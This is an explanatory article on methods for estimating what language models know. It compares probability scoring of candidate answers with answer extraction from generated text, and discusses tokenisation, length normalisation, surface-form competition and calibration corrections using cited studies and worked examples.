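# Reading a language model's knowledge from token probabilities and from generated text

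## What it means to read a model's knowledge from its output

A large language model is a program that takes in some text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. After training on very large collections of writing, it can complete sentences about capital cities, birth dates and the habits of birds, and researchers have tried for years to measure how much of this information a given model has learned. They mostly either supply possible answers and read off the probability the model gives to each, or let the model write a reply and then find the answer in the text. They usually use a program to find the answers, since a single experiment may produce thousands of replies.

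The two methods often disagree, even about the same facts. Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, tested four openly available models on 12 kinds of fact with human-written prompts. On average, the generated text contained the correct answer for 45% of the facts. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities of 100 candidate answers, the correct one had the highest probability for 71%. Random guessing among 100 candidates would be right 1% of the time, so luck explains almost none of the gap. Much of the gap probably comes from the candidate list, which excludes every continuation that is not an answer of the right kind.

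### Tokens and sampling

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, most tokens are roughly whole words, often with a space attached, as Jurafsky and Martin explain in *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a standard textbook. Words in other languages are split into more pieces. The German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words but 27 tokens, including three for *Trägheit* ("inertia").

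After any stretch of text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, called a token probability. The textbook's example is the phrase "So long and thanks for", with the vocabulary cut down to four tokens: "all" (0.44), "the" (0.33), "your" (0.15) and "that" (0.08). Papers often print the logarithms of these probabilities, called logprobs. Logprobs are zero or negative, and a logprob closer to zero means a more probable token. For example, the natural logarithm of 0.44 is about −0.82.

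To turn these numbers into text, a second program picks one token, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. If it picks "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77 and "your" 0.17. The program repeats these steps until it picks a token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit.

The generated text depends heavily on how the program picks tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt yields the same text every time. Random sampling draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so "all" would follow in about 44 runs out of 100 and "that" in about 8. Most practical systems divide the model's raw scores by a constant, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. In Jurafsky and Martin's calculation for the same four tokens, a temperature of 0.5 raises "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and 0.1 raises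 it to 0.95, which is nearly greedy. A temperature of 10 flattens the four probabilities to between 0.23 and 0.27.

A language model on its own therefore produces no text. In *The Era of Semantic Decoding*, Peyrard, Josifoski and West (2024) state formally that the model supplies only a distribution over next tokens, and that the same model gives different outputs with a different decoding algorithm. A generated answer depends on both the model and the settings the researcher chose, but the model's own probability for "all" stays at 0.44 whatever those settings are.

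### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Developers usually train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Developers then train it on instructions paired with suitable responses to produce an instruction-tuned model. They often train it further on people's preferences between alternative replies. Jurafsky and Martin attribute a model's ability to follow requests and stay helpful to these later stages. The later stages also change how the model begins a reply, which matters to anyone measuring its knowledge.

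A base model continues a text the way similar texts tend to continue. When Wu and colleagues gave the base model Llama2-7B the words "Peter Grünberg was born in", they wanted the physicist's year of birth. The model continued with "Munich in 1939 and obtained", giving the right year but putting a place before it, and the wrong place (Grünberg was born in Plzeň). When they put two sentences of the same form before the prompt, each ending in a year, the model immediately produced "1939". Its stored information was the same in both runs, and the examples only showed it what kind of answer to give.

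An instruction-tuned model asked "What is the capital of France?" will typically reply with a sentence such as "The capital of France is Paris," in which "Paris" is the sixth word. The probability of "Paris" as the first token may therefore be tiny, even though the model writes "Paris" somewhere in the reply nearly every time. Chat systems normally place a hidden system prompt before the user's question, and this can also change the first-token probability. For example, a system prompt that asks for concise answers raises it by making a bare "Paris" more likely.

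The difference complicates comparisons between base and chat-tuned models. Wu and colleagues found that chat-tuned models scored below their base versions in almost all cases, and concluded that tuning reduces how much knowledge one can extract. But their inputs were bare lists such as "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein", which look more like fragments of web text than a user's question, so some of the drop may come from the format.

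### One fact, asked two ways

Researchers commonly write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). The subject and relation make up the question, and the object is the answer. Databases such as Wikidata hold millions of these triples, which a program can turn into test questions.

To score candidate answers, a researcher gives the model "The capital of France is" and reads off the probabilities of "Paris" and "London" as the next token. Suppose they are 0.62 and 0.004 (invented figures). Paris wins by a factor of 155. The other 0.376 went to tokens like "a", "the" and "located", and the comparison ignores it. Had the two figures been 0.0062 and 0.00004, Paris would have won by the same factor, and yet the model would hardly ever have written either word at that point. Scoring shows which of the listed answers the model ranks higher. How often the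 model would give that answer unprompted is a separate matter. (An answer of several tokens, such as "Buenos Aires", needs one more step, which multiplies the probabilities of its tokens.)

In free generation, the researcher asks the model a question, lets it write a reply, and applies an extraction rule, a procedure that turns the text into one recorded answer or "no answer". A simple rule would be to record the first city in the text. This rule would record Paris for "The capital of France is Paris" and "no answer" for "France has had the same capital for centuries". It would record Lyon for "People sometimes guess Lyon, but the capital is Paris", so the experiment would score a correct reply as an error.

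In their own generation test, Wu and colleagues have the model produce a fixed number of tokens and check whether the correct object occurs among them, which avoids the need to extract an answer. This check would accept the sentence about Lyon, and also "The capital is Lyon, not Paris". The length of the text also matters, as they say of earlier studies that used the same check, because a longer text has more chances to contain the right word.

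### From filled blanks to written replies

*Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) credits the fill-in-the-blank test, or cloze test, to a 1953 paper by Taylor. Its wide use on language models began with LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), which Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). They took facts from Wikidata and three other sources and turned each into a sentence with the object missing, such as "Dante was born in ____". For the database relations, they wrote one template per relation by hand. Each model ranked about 21,000 tokens as fillers for the blank. By their definition, a model knows a fact if it can predict the missing object.

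The strongest model tested was BERT-large, a 2018 model that uses the words on both sides of a blank. It ranked the correct token first for 32.3% of some 34,000 Wikidata facts, and for 74.5% of those where each subject has one object and each object one subject, as with capitals. Across all the facts, the correct token was among its top ten about 60% of the time, so how much BERT "knew" depended heavily on how many of its top answers were counted. Counting only the first could be harsh. For "English bulldog is a subclass of ____", the expected answer was "dog", but BERT ranked "dogs" first, with a logprob of −0.3, and "dog" third, with −2.4, which counted as a miss.

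LAMA accepted only answers that are a single token. Petroni and colleagues explained that producing several tokens requires a decoding procedure with adjustable settings, such as how many partial answers to keep and how to correct for length, and that these would "obscure the knowledge we are trying to measure". This was a reasonable choice for BERT, which was not built to write text from left to right, but it made the set of usable questions depend on each model's vocabulary. *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020) had to drop about 15% of LAMA to fit another model, RoBERTa, and warned against comparing RoBERTa's scores directly with BERT's. Models that read only from left to right, as today's chat models do, also cannot use the words that follow a blank in mid-sentence. *Knowledge-Aware Language Model Pretraining* (2020) notes that LAMA tests such models only on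 blanks at the end.

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, also pointed out that LAMA gives a model no way to indicate that it doesn't know the answer. They inserted "not" into LAMA's sentences and found that the models often filled the blank with the same word. BERT-large completed "Birds can ____" with "fly" at a logprob of −0.5 and "Birds cannot ____" with "fly" at −0.3, so "fly" got a higher probability in the false sentence. Although these findings are about models from 2018 and 2019, the problem with the method remains, because a high probability for the right word can come from a loose association between "birds" and "fly".

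Left-to-right models and instruction tuning made it convenient for researchers to ask an ordinary question, request an answer in a certain form, and accept answers of any length. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) notes that fill-in-the-blank tests can underestimate what left-to-right models recall, and describes the question-and-answer datasets that researchers developed for these models. By then the definition of knowledge had also changed. *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, counts a model as having mastered a piece of knowledge when its output belongs to the set of correct answers. Under this definition, the result again depends on decoding settings, which LAMA had excluded, and researchers must also find the answer in the text.

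### Grammatical terms for finding an answer

Many extraction rules rely on grammar, and a few terms are enough to follow them. Take the sentence "She plays an old string instrument."

A word's part of speech is its grammatical class, such as verb ("plays"), adjective ("old") or noun ("string" and "instrument"). A phrase's head noun names the kind of thing the phrase refers to. In "an old string instrument", the head noun is "instrument", and "string" narrows down which sort. A program that takes the first noun in the phrase as the head noun would wrongly pick "string".

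A dependency parse links each word to the word it depends on and names the relation. Jurafsky and Martin describe it as a set of directed relations between pairs of words. One word in each pair is the head and the other is its dependent. One word, the root, depends on nothing (TESOL, *Dependency Parsing in Computational Linguistics*). Here the root is "plays". "She" depends on it as subject and "instrument" as object, while "an", "old" and "string" all depend on "instrument". A program can follow these links from "plays" to its object, "instrument", however many words separate them.

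### Knowledge and belief

Comparing the two methods requires only a modest sense of "believes" and "knows". A model believes an answer if it has a stable tendency to favour that answer over its rivals, and it knows the answer if the answer is also true. The tendency is stable if it persists when the question is reworded and when it is run again. The comparison with rivals matters because a probability means little by itself. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, likewise define a model's belief as high confidence relative to the other values a statement could take, arguing that most models give fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence. BERT's "fly" does not qualify as a belief in this sense, since the model preferred the same word when the sentence meant the opposite.

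Even a stable preference may reflect narrower knowledge than it appears to. Wu and colleagues consider a model that completes "France Paris; Spain Madrid; Germany" with "Berlin". The model has linked Germany to Berlin as France is linked to Paris. The list cannot show whether the model connects that link with the English word "capital", and neither test guarantees that the model can use the fact to say where the German parliament sits.

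The definition is disputed, and philosophers have several stricter accounts of knowledge. In a survey by Fierro and colleagues, 54% of philosophers said that language models do not currently know things, compared with 31% of computer scientists. Belief is also disputed. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes two views on which a preference among city names would be weak evidence of belief. Many philosophers who treat belief as a disposition to behave in certain ways hold that one cannot specify a belief without also specifying desires. Interpretationists, including Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that make sense as rational in light of them.

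Recent evidence makes the modest sense easier to defend for strong models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases, in settings including screening patients for kidney disease. They checked whether one number per case, inferred from some of the answers, could predict the rest. The predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time for highly capable models, compared with 50% by chance, and did much worse for weaker models. Smolin and Wilder call that number a degree of belief because it predicts behaviour, but they accept that a sceptic could agree with every result and still not call it a belief.

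## Scoring candidate answers by their probability

Scoring candidate answers suits large tests, because no program has to find an answer in a written reply. Ding (2026), in *JET*, used this method on consumer graphics cards to test models on all 14,042 test questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The most accurate model, Qwen3.5-27B, ranked the correct answer first on 85% of the questions.

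Scoring requires access to the model's probabilities, which many companies do not provide. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of advanced mathematics, reports results from candidate scoring for open-weight models and from written answers for closed ones. Differences between the two groups' results may therefore come partly from the difference in method.

### The procedure

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a model knows what kind of thing a violin is. They write the prompt "A violin is a type of" and choose two candidate answers, "guitar" and "bowed string instrument".

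To compare "guitar" and "bowed string instrument" as completions of "A violin is a type of", a researcher runs the model on the prompt followed by each candidate. A left-to-right model computes next-token probabilities at every position in a text, using only what comes before, so the researcher can look up the probability of "guitar" after the prompt. The longer candidate requires three probabilities: "bowed" after the prompt, "string" after the prompt plus "bowed", and "instrument" after the prompt plus "bowed string". Feeding in the candidate's own tokens, even where the model gives another word a higher probability, is called teacher forcing. The researcher then combines each candidate's probabilities into one score and ranks the candidates.

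Decoding settings don't affect these scores, but small numerical differences do. When Ding ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the same graphics card through two software interfaces, the model's top-ranked answer differed on 328 of the 14,042 questions. Overall accuracy was nearly the same (82.57% and 82.62%) because about as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

### Combining the token probabilities

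The simplest score is the string probability, which multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer:

P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × … × P(token n | prompt, tokens 1 to n−1)

Programs usually add the tokens' logprobs instead of multiplying their probabilities, since a product of many small numbers can become too small for a computer to store accurately. The sum is the logarithm of the product, so the ranking of the candidate answers stays the same.

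Every extra token multiplies the score by a number below one, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. Many researchers therefore divide the summed logprobs by the number of tokens. Converted back into a probability, this is the nth root of the product, or the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and *LUMOS* (2026) reports answer probabilities in this form. Here are all three scores for the violin, with invented probabilities and each word counted as one token:

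| | "guitar" | "bowed string instrument" |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.04 | 0.05, 0.60, 0.90 |
| String probability | 0.04 | 0.05 × 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.027 |
| Its logarithm | −3.219 | −2.996 − 0.511 − 0.105 = −3.612 |
| Logarithm per token | −3.219 | −3.612 ÷ 3 = −1.204 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.04 | 0.30 |

The string probability picks "guitar", which is wrong, and the length-normalised version picks the right answer by a wide margin.

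Normalisation can also go wrong, because the later words of a phrase are often easy to predict. For example, if the tokens of "bowed wind instrument" have probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.90, its string probability is 0.00045 and its length-normalised probability is about 0.077. If "fiddle", a good answer, has a probability of 0.03, the model is about 67 times more likely to continue with it than with the nonsensical phrase, but the normalised score ranks the phrase higher. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) found a real case of this in a test of verb agreement. After the early stages of training, two-token singular verbs always had a higher average logprob than their one-token plurals, so the normalised score always ranked the singular higher.

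Another option is to divide the logprob by the number of characters, which does not depend on how a model splits words. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, found a small advantage for this method in a large comparison of scoring methods. However, "fiddle" would still score lower than "bowed wind instrument", with a logprob per character of −0.58 compared with −0.37.

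No correction works best in every case. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), a study of very small models, found that dividing by the number of characters often beat dividing by the number of tokens on two tests of common sense, but not for every training method. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) uses no correction for a grammar test and divides by the number of characters for five other tests. For three more, it compares the answer's probability with its probability after the bare prompt "Answer:", which lowers the score of answers that are probable whatever the question. Ding applies no correction and notes that the wording and length of the answers affect the result.

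Choosing candidates of equal length from the start is safer. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) trained models on facts about invented things, such as "hodger gruffres branely", to test whether a model would extend a property from one thing to others in the same category. Comparing whole phrases such as "gruffres branely" and "crambles peedly" was unreliable. Some invented names resembled real words ("cokol" is close to the Czech for falcon), which made the results unstable. The researchers instead put the same verb in the prompt for both candidates and compared only the adverbs, which had the same number of tokens and different first tokens. They also averaged the scores over 12 sentence templates so that no single phrasing could decide the result.

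### The whole answer or only its first token

If every candidate is a single token, the researcher needs only one probability for each. Some researchers also score longer answers by their first token alone, which is quicker but can confuse answers that start with the same token. According to a table in *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026), the Qwen2.5 models split "unbelievably" into "un", "belie" and "vably". A first-token score for "unbelievably" would therefore be the score for "un", which also covers every other word that starts with that token.

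Researchers often avoid the problem of unequal answer lengths by listing the answers in the prompt with the letters A to D and reading the probability of each letter. The model then also has to connect the right answer with its letter. Qian and colleagues compared this format with a cloze format, in which the prompt leaves out the alternatives and the researcher scores the full text of each answer. Their main experiments used 26 models with 2 billion parameters each. They had no independent way of knowing which format was right, so they preferred formats whose scores rose steadily during training, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently. By these criteria, the cloze format did better in 76% of its comparisons with other formats, and the lettered format in 20%. For three larger models the figures were 61% and 38%, which fits the view that small models have not yet learned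 to use the letters.

After training on the lettered format, the very small models in *Punching Above Their Weight* were consistently better at producing the right letter than at ranking the text of the answers. A lettered test therefore measures some skill with the format as well as knowledge of the subject.

### Spaces, capitals and alternative wordings

Most models use different tokens for a word with and without a leading space. In Llama 3.1, "D" is token 35 and "D" with a leading space is token 423. When a prompt ends with "Answer:", the researcher can either add a space to the prompt and read the probability of the bare letter, or leave the space out and read the probability of the letter with its leading space. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tried both on 15 models. Keeping the space with the letter raised every model's accuracy on MMLU, by up to 2.5 percentage points, and moved Qwen 2.5 72B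 into first place, ahead of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. On HellaSwag, another multiple-choice test, it raised Qwen 2.5 72B's accuracy by over 11%.

Ordinary words have more variants because they can be capitalised. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told a model to interpret one word as another, for instance "letter" as "mouse". They measured the probability of both words after sentences such as "The cat chased the tiny gray". For each word, they took the first token of four forms (lowercase and capitalised, each with and without a leading space) and added up the probabilities of the distinct tokens.

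Suppose the four forms of "mouse" have probabilities of 0.40, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. The probability of the word as a whole is their sum, 0.50, because only one token can come next. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) instead takes the larger of the probabilities with and without a space. Taking the largest of these four would give 0.40. The difference between the sum and the maximum is small when one form has most of the probability, and grows as the probability is spread more evenly.

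Probabilities can also be added across different words that count as the same answer. In the LAMA example of the English bulldog, BERT's logprobs for "dogs" and "dog" correspond to probabilities of about 0.74 and 0.09. These add up to 0.83, so BERT would have passed if the researchers had accepted both words. Ding does not add the probabilities of alternative phrasings, so the scores can be affected by surface-form competition, in which different wordings of one answer split the probability.

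When adding the probabilities of longer answers, researchers need to avoid counting the same text twice. An answer's string probability covers every text that begins with that answer, unless the researcher also scores a token that marks the end. For example, the probability of "string" already includes that of "string instrument".

### Adjectives and the closed list

Testing a language model on the properties of ordinary things is harder than testing it on capital cities. A strawberry is red, sweet, small and edible, so a question about its properties has several correct answers. People also seldom write down facts as obvious as its colour.

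Apidianaki and Garí Soler (2021), in *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly*, tested BERT on 509 nouns for which volunteers in an earlier study had listed typical properties. They tried 11 templates, each with a blank that BERT could fill with any token in its vocabulary. The most successful template had the form "Most balloons are ____". With this wording, the larger version of BERT had at least one of the listed adjectives among its top ten answers for 287 nouns, or 56%.

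The marking was rather harsh because BERT could answer with any word in its vocabulary. The volunteers had described a bomb as "lethal", so "deadly" counted as an error. For mittens they had listed "knitted" and "colourful", while BERT predicted colours and words like "thick" and "thin". When the researchers also accepted dictionary synonyms, accuracy went up.

*Visualizing the Obvious* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) used the same 509 nouns but limited the answers to a closed list. For a prompt such as "Strawberries are ____", each model ranked the 209 adjectives that the volunteers had used for any of the nouns. With the "Most … are" template, BERT-large had a correct adjective in its top five for 60% of nouns, a better result than it got with ten guesses from its whole vocabulary. Both studies used the same model and template, so the improvement probably comes more from the list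 than from any difference in knowledge.

BERT-large ranked a correct adjective first for 27% of nouns, compared with 1% for a random order. But ranking the adjectives by how often each appears directly before the noun in a large collection of web text put a correct one first for 23% of nouns. Much of BERT's success could therefore come from learning which words people tend to put together.

A closed list also lets researchers score adjectives that are split into several tokens. BERT splits "colorful" into "color" and "ful", and a single blank can only hold one token. Because Yang and colleagues knew the candidates in advance, they could hide each piece in turn, read its logprob and take the average. If "color" has a probability of 0.02 and "ful" 0.5 (again invented), the average logprob is −2.30, the same as for a one-piece adjective with a probability of 0.10. This method probably scores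 words of several pieces too high. When BERT predicts "color", its input includes "ful", which few other pieces would fit in front of, whereas a left-to-right model has to predict "color" without that help.

### Categories

Tests of category membership use prompts such as "Trout is a type of ____". *Distilling Hypernymy Relations from Language Models* (Jain and Espinosa Anke, 2022) tried to rebuild whole classification trees with such prompts, for subjects including food, science and equipment. It measured success with an F-score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of proposed links that are correct with the share of true links found.

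For equipment, BERT-large scored 28.4 when it could answer with any token and 37.8 when it had to choose from the terms in the tree. For food, its score rose only from 22.9 to 24.9. RoBERTa, a similar model, did worse when restricted to the list of terms, and its smaller version fell from 26.3 to zero on equipment. Restricting the choice should not lower a score, because a correct answer that ranks first in the whole vocabulary also ranks first in any list that contains it. The list must have left out the tokens RoBERTa was using, probably because RoBERTa stores most words with a leading space and the program looked them up without one.

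The wording of the prompt mattered even more than the list. "Is a type of" had an average F-score of 25.5 and "is a" had 7.4, although "is a" appeared over 600 times as often in BERT's training text. Jain and Espinosa Anke attribute the gap to the ambiguity of "is a", which can introduce many things besides a category.

Single-token blanks were a serious limit here too, since only 30% of the terms in the environmental tree belonged to a category whose name was a single token. To include the others, the researchers scored whole sentences, comparing "Trout is a type of fish" with "Trout is a type of mammal" and so on through every term. A left-to-right model gives all these sentences the same probability up to "of", so ranking the sentences also ranks the categories by their string probabilities. With this method, GPT-2 scored 24.9 on food and 37.7 on equipment, about the same as BERT with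 the closed list. The researchers did not correct for length, so longer category names were still at a disadvantage.

### Plausible and easy wrong answers

The difficulty of a closed list depends on its wrong answers. If the alternatives to "bowed string instrument" are "vegetable" and "river", a model can pass without knowing anything specific about violins.

*COMPS* (2022) controls for this by varying how similar the wrong answer is to the right one. It takes a property, such as having striped patterns, and pairs an animal that has it, the zebra, with one that does not. In the easiest version, the other animal is chosen at random, in this case a bat. In the harder versions, it is the animal most similar to a zebra, as measured by its place in a classification of animals, the number of properties they share, or how often the two words appear together. A model that only vaguely associates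 African grazing animals with stripes should do well when the alternative is a bat and badly when it is a close relative of the zebra. *XCOMPS* (2025) extends the test to several other languages, using the same 521 concepts and the same range of alternatives.

Using only similar alternatives can make a test too hard to show whether a model that fails has at least a rough idea of the answer. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024) takes half of its non-members from things that resemble the category and half from things that do not, which lets researchers measure how much resemblance alone misleads the model.

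### Relative and absolute scores

Many programs divide each candidate's string probability by the total for the list, so the results add up to one. In Ding's example, two answers with probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02 become 0.75 and 0.25. Adding to the list changes these figures, which look like degrees of confidence, but not the model's own probabilities. A third answer with a probability of 0.02 would lower the leading answer from 0.75 to 0.60. Listing the leading answer twice instead would give each copy 0.43.

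As with Paris and London, the relative figures don't show how much probability falls outside the list. In Goworek and Dubossarsky's experiment, before the model received any instruction to reinterpret words, the natural word for the sentence had an average probability of only 18% and the other candidate had almost none, so over 80% went to words the researchers were not measuring. After the instruction, the substitute word rose to 59% and the natural one fell to 2%. The reversal is clear, but the relative figures alone would have made the first result look like near certainty.

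Qian and colleagues also compared ways of turning scores into a test result. For the 2-billion-parameter models, the correct answer's score, considered without the alternatives, won 93% of its comparisons with other measures. Accuracy, which counts only whether the correct answer scored highest, won 6%. A small model's probability for the correct answer can rise for a long time before it overtakes the others, and accuracy misses that progress. For the larger models, the figures were 63% and 37%. These comparisons show which measure follows training most closely, which may not be the best measure of what a model knows.

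Together, these choices can reverse a result. Qian and colleagues scored six Norwegian models with two setups that differed in the answer format, the length correction, the measure of success and two details of averaging. The two setups ranked the models in largely opposite orders, and the model that came first in one came last in the other.

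## Why the probability of an answer string can mislead

The probability of an answer depends partly on factors unrelated to whether it is right, including how many other ways there are to phrase it, how common its words are, how many tokens it contains, and whether the prompt makes a bare answer likely. Researchers have found corrections for most of these effects, but a correction that improves results on one test often worsens them on another.

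### Several wordings for one answer

The probabilities of all possible replies add up to one, so every wording takes probability away from the others. Holtzman, West and colleagues named this effect in *Surface Form Competition* (2021). Their main example is a question from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, about what a human should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option is "whirlpool bath", but a model is more likely to write "bathtub". Suppose it gives "bathtub" a probability of 0.40, "a bathtub" 0.20, "whirlpool bath" 0.01 and "puddle" 0.03 (invented figures). The three bath answers total 0.61, about 20 times the probability of "puddle". But neither form of "bathtub" is on the list, so a researcher who scores only the listed answers will record "puddle" as the model's answer.

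Rewording an answer can change its rank even when the meaning stays the same. When asked which North American nation has the most people, GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, ranked "USA" above "Canada". When "U.S. of A." replaced "USA" in the list of answers, it ranked "Canada" first.

The most direct remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the wordings, as with the four forms of "mouse". This is easy when there are only a few. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, asked models whether statements about characters in short stories were true or false. They added up the probabilities of "True", "true" and "TRUE", did the same for "False", and recorded the answer with the larger total. If the three forms of "true" have probabilities of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.01, and the forms of "false" have 0.25, 0.05 and almost nothing,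 the answer is "true" by 0.36 to 0.30, although "False" is the most probable single token. Such cases must have been rare in their data, since picking the most probable single token gave almost identical results.

Most answers can be worded in too many ways to list, and some wordings don't clearly belong to any one answer. In an example from Wagner and Abend's *Express Your Doubts* (2026), "The coin landed on heads" clearly counts as heads, but it is hard to say how to count "probably heads". The paper argues more broadly that token probabilities are not estimates of how likely events are.

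### Dividing by a neutral prompt

Holtzman and colleagues proposed a correction that needs no list of synonyms. It divides the answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral prompt:

corrected score = P(answer | question) ÷ P(answer | neutral prompt)

For CommonsenseQA, the neutral prompt was "? the answer is:". An unusual wording has a low probability after both prompts, so its rarity largely cancels out. Here is the calculation for the bath, again with invented probabilities:

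| | "whirlpool bath" | "puddle" |
|---|---|---|
| After the question | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| After the neutral prompt | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |
| Corrected score | 1,000 | 100 |

Given the prompt "The bar closed because", GPT-3 assigned "it was crowded" a higher probability than "it was 3 AM", although bars usually close at a fixed hour. Dividing each answer's probability by its probability after "because" alone put "it was 3 AM" first.

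The same example shows how much wording affects an answer's probability. "It was 3:30AM" explains the closing just as well as "it was 3 AM", but its logprob was about −20 instead of −16, which makes it about 55 times less probable. The researchers then reversed the order, scoring "the bar closed" after each explanation, and the logprob was about −12 for both.

On the 16 tests they used, the correction came first or tied for first in 63% to 87% of cases, depending on the model. These are some of the results for the largest version of GPT-3, as percentages of correct answers:

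| Test | String probability | Average logprob per token | Neutral-prompt correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |

The correction clearly helped on many tests, but it is less clear that it did so by removing competition between wordings. To show that it did, Holtzman and colleagues reversed a whole test of causes and effects, as they had with the bar example, so that the scored sentence was the same for every option. If competition had been lowering the accuracy of plain string probability, that method should have scored higher on the reversed test. It scored higher for four of the eight models, the same for one, and lower for three, including the largest, which fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. The reversed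 sentences may have sounded less natural, which could have hidden some of the benefit.

The correction can also introduce an error. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) point out that it penalises any answer that is right for many different questions. For example, if the question is what roots take up from the soil, "water" might have a probability of 0.50 after the question and 0.02 after the neutral prompt, which gives it a corrected score of 25. If "brine" has a probability of 0.001 after the question and 0.00001 after the neutral prompt, its score is 100. "Brine" then ranks above "water", although the model is 500 times more likely to answer "water".

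### Probability outside the list

Wiegreffe and colleagues also worked out when competing wordings cannot matter. If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, only 0.10 is left for everything else. Even if all of that went to other words for a puddle, puddles would have 0.45 and the bath would still win. In general, other wordings cannot change the top answer if the probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between the two leading answers:

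1 − (sum of the listed answers' probabilities) < P(first answer) − P(second answer)

The rule assumes that no listed answer is the beginning of another, as "string" is of "string instrument".

At the other extreme, almost all the probability lies outside the list. Suppose a researcher asks a chat model whether a whale is a fish and finds a probability of 0.0004 for "yes" and 0.0006 for "no". The other 99.9% is on other tokens, perhaps "A", an opening such as "Sure" or the start of a refusal. Differences between such small probabilities are unreliable, and a slight change to the prompt could easily reverse them. Dividing the two probabilities by their total hides this, because the resulting 40% and 60% look like a mild preference for "no".

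The usual remedy is to show the model what form the answer should take, by listing the options in the prompt or giving a worked example. Wiegreffe and colleagues tried this with six models on three multiple-choice tests. When the prompt listed the options by letter and included one worked example, every model put nearly 100% of the probability on the listed letters. When instruction-tuned models were given two examples, competing wordings could have changed at most 5% of the answers.

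Accuracy did not always rise with the probability on the listed answers. Two base models, OpenAI's curie and Meta's OPT 30B, were most accurate when the prompt contained only the question, which was also when they assigned the listed answers the least probability. For curie on MMLU, the rank correlation between accuracy and this probability was −0.84, where −1 would mean that one always fell as the other rose. For Google's instruction-tuned FLAN-T5, it was 1.00.

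This makes sense if the list mainly shows a model which words count as answers. On MMLU without worked examples, showing the options raised their total probability from about zero to 67% on average. Adding the question raised the total by only 3 more percentage points but raised accuracy by 12 points. A high total therefore shows that the model is using the expected format, but it is weak evidence that the model can answer correctly.

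The neutral-prompt correction always improved accuracy when the prompt left out the options, but it generally made the two strongest models, FLAN-T5 and OpenAI's text-davinci-003, less accurate. For base models, Wiegreffe and colleagues advise leaving the options out of the prompt and using the correction. For instruction-tuned models, they advise listing the options by letter and skipping the correction. The models they tested date from 2023 or earlier, but the advice for instruction-tuned models probably suits today's chat models better, as long as the researcher also checks whether the model is biased towards particular letters.

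### Long answers and shared first tokens

Dividing the logprob by the number of tokens offsets the disadvantage of long answers, but it can overcorrect, as it did for "bowed wind instrument". A wrong answer can even score higher than the right one because it contains more filler. For example, the prompt might be "A galvanised bucket is coated with" and the answers "zinc" (0.04) and "a layer of tin", whose four tokens have probabilities of 0.30, 0.20, 0.98 and 0.02. The model is 34 times more likely to write "zinc", but the length-normalised probability of "a layer of tin" is 0.19, compared with 0.04 for "zinc". Rewording the first answer as "a layer of zinc" would remove the problem.

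Holtzman and colleagues offer an explanation for why dividing by length works as often as it does. The usual way of building a model's vocabulary produces tokens that are about equally common, so rare text tends to take more of them. An answer's length is therefore a rough measure of its rarity, so dividing by length partly corrects for rarity, as the neutral prompt does.

The researchers name three tests on which the neutral-prompt correction did not consistently beat the other methods. One was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, which was so hard for these models that almost no method did better than always giving the more common answer. The results on the other two, HellaSwag and ARC Easy, are consistent with the explanation based on rarity. HellaSwag's wrong endings are machine-written and often on topic but odd in themselves. That oddness lowers an ending's probability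 after any prompt, so the correction removes a useful clue that the ending is wrong. In ARC Easy, many right answers are stock phrases, such as "ocean water evaporates and then condenses in the air". Plain string probability favours familiar phrases and did best there, so some of its 73.5% score may reflect familiarity with the wording more than knowledge of science.

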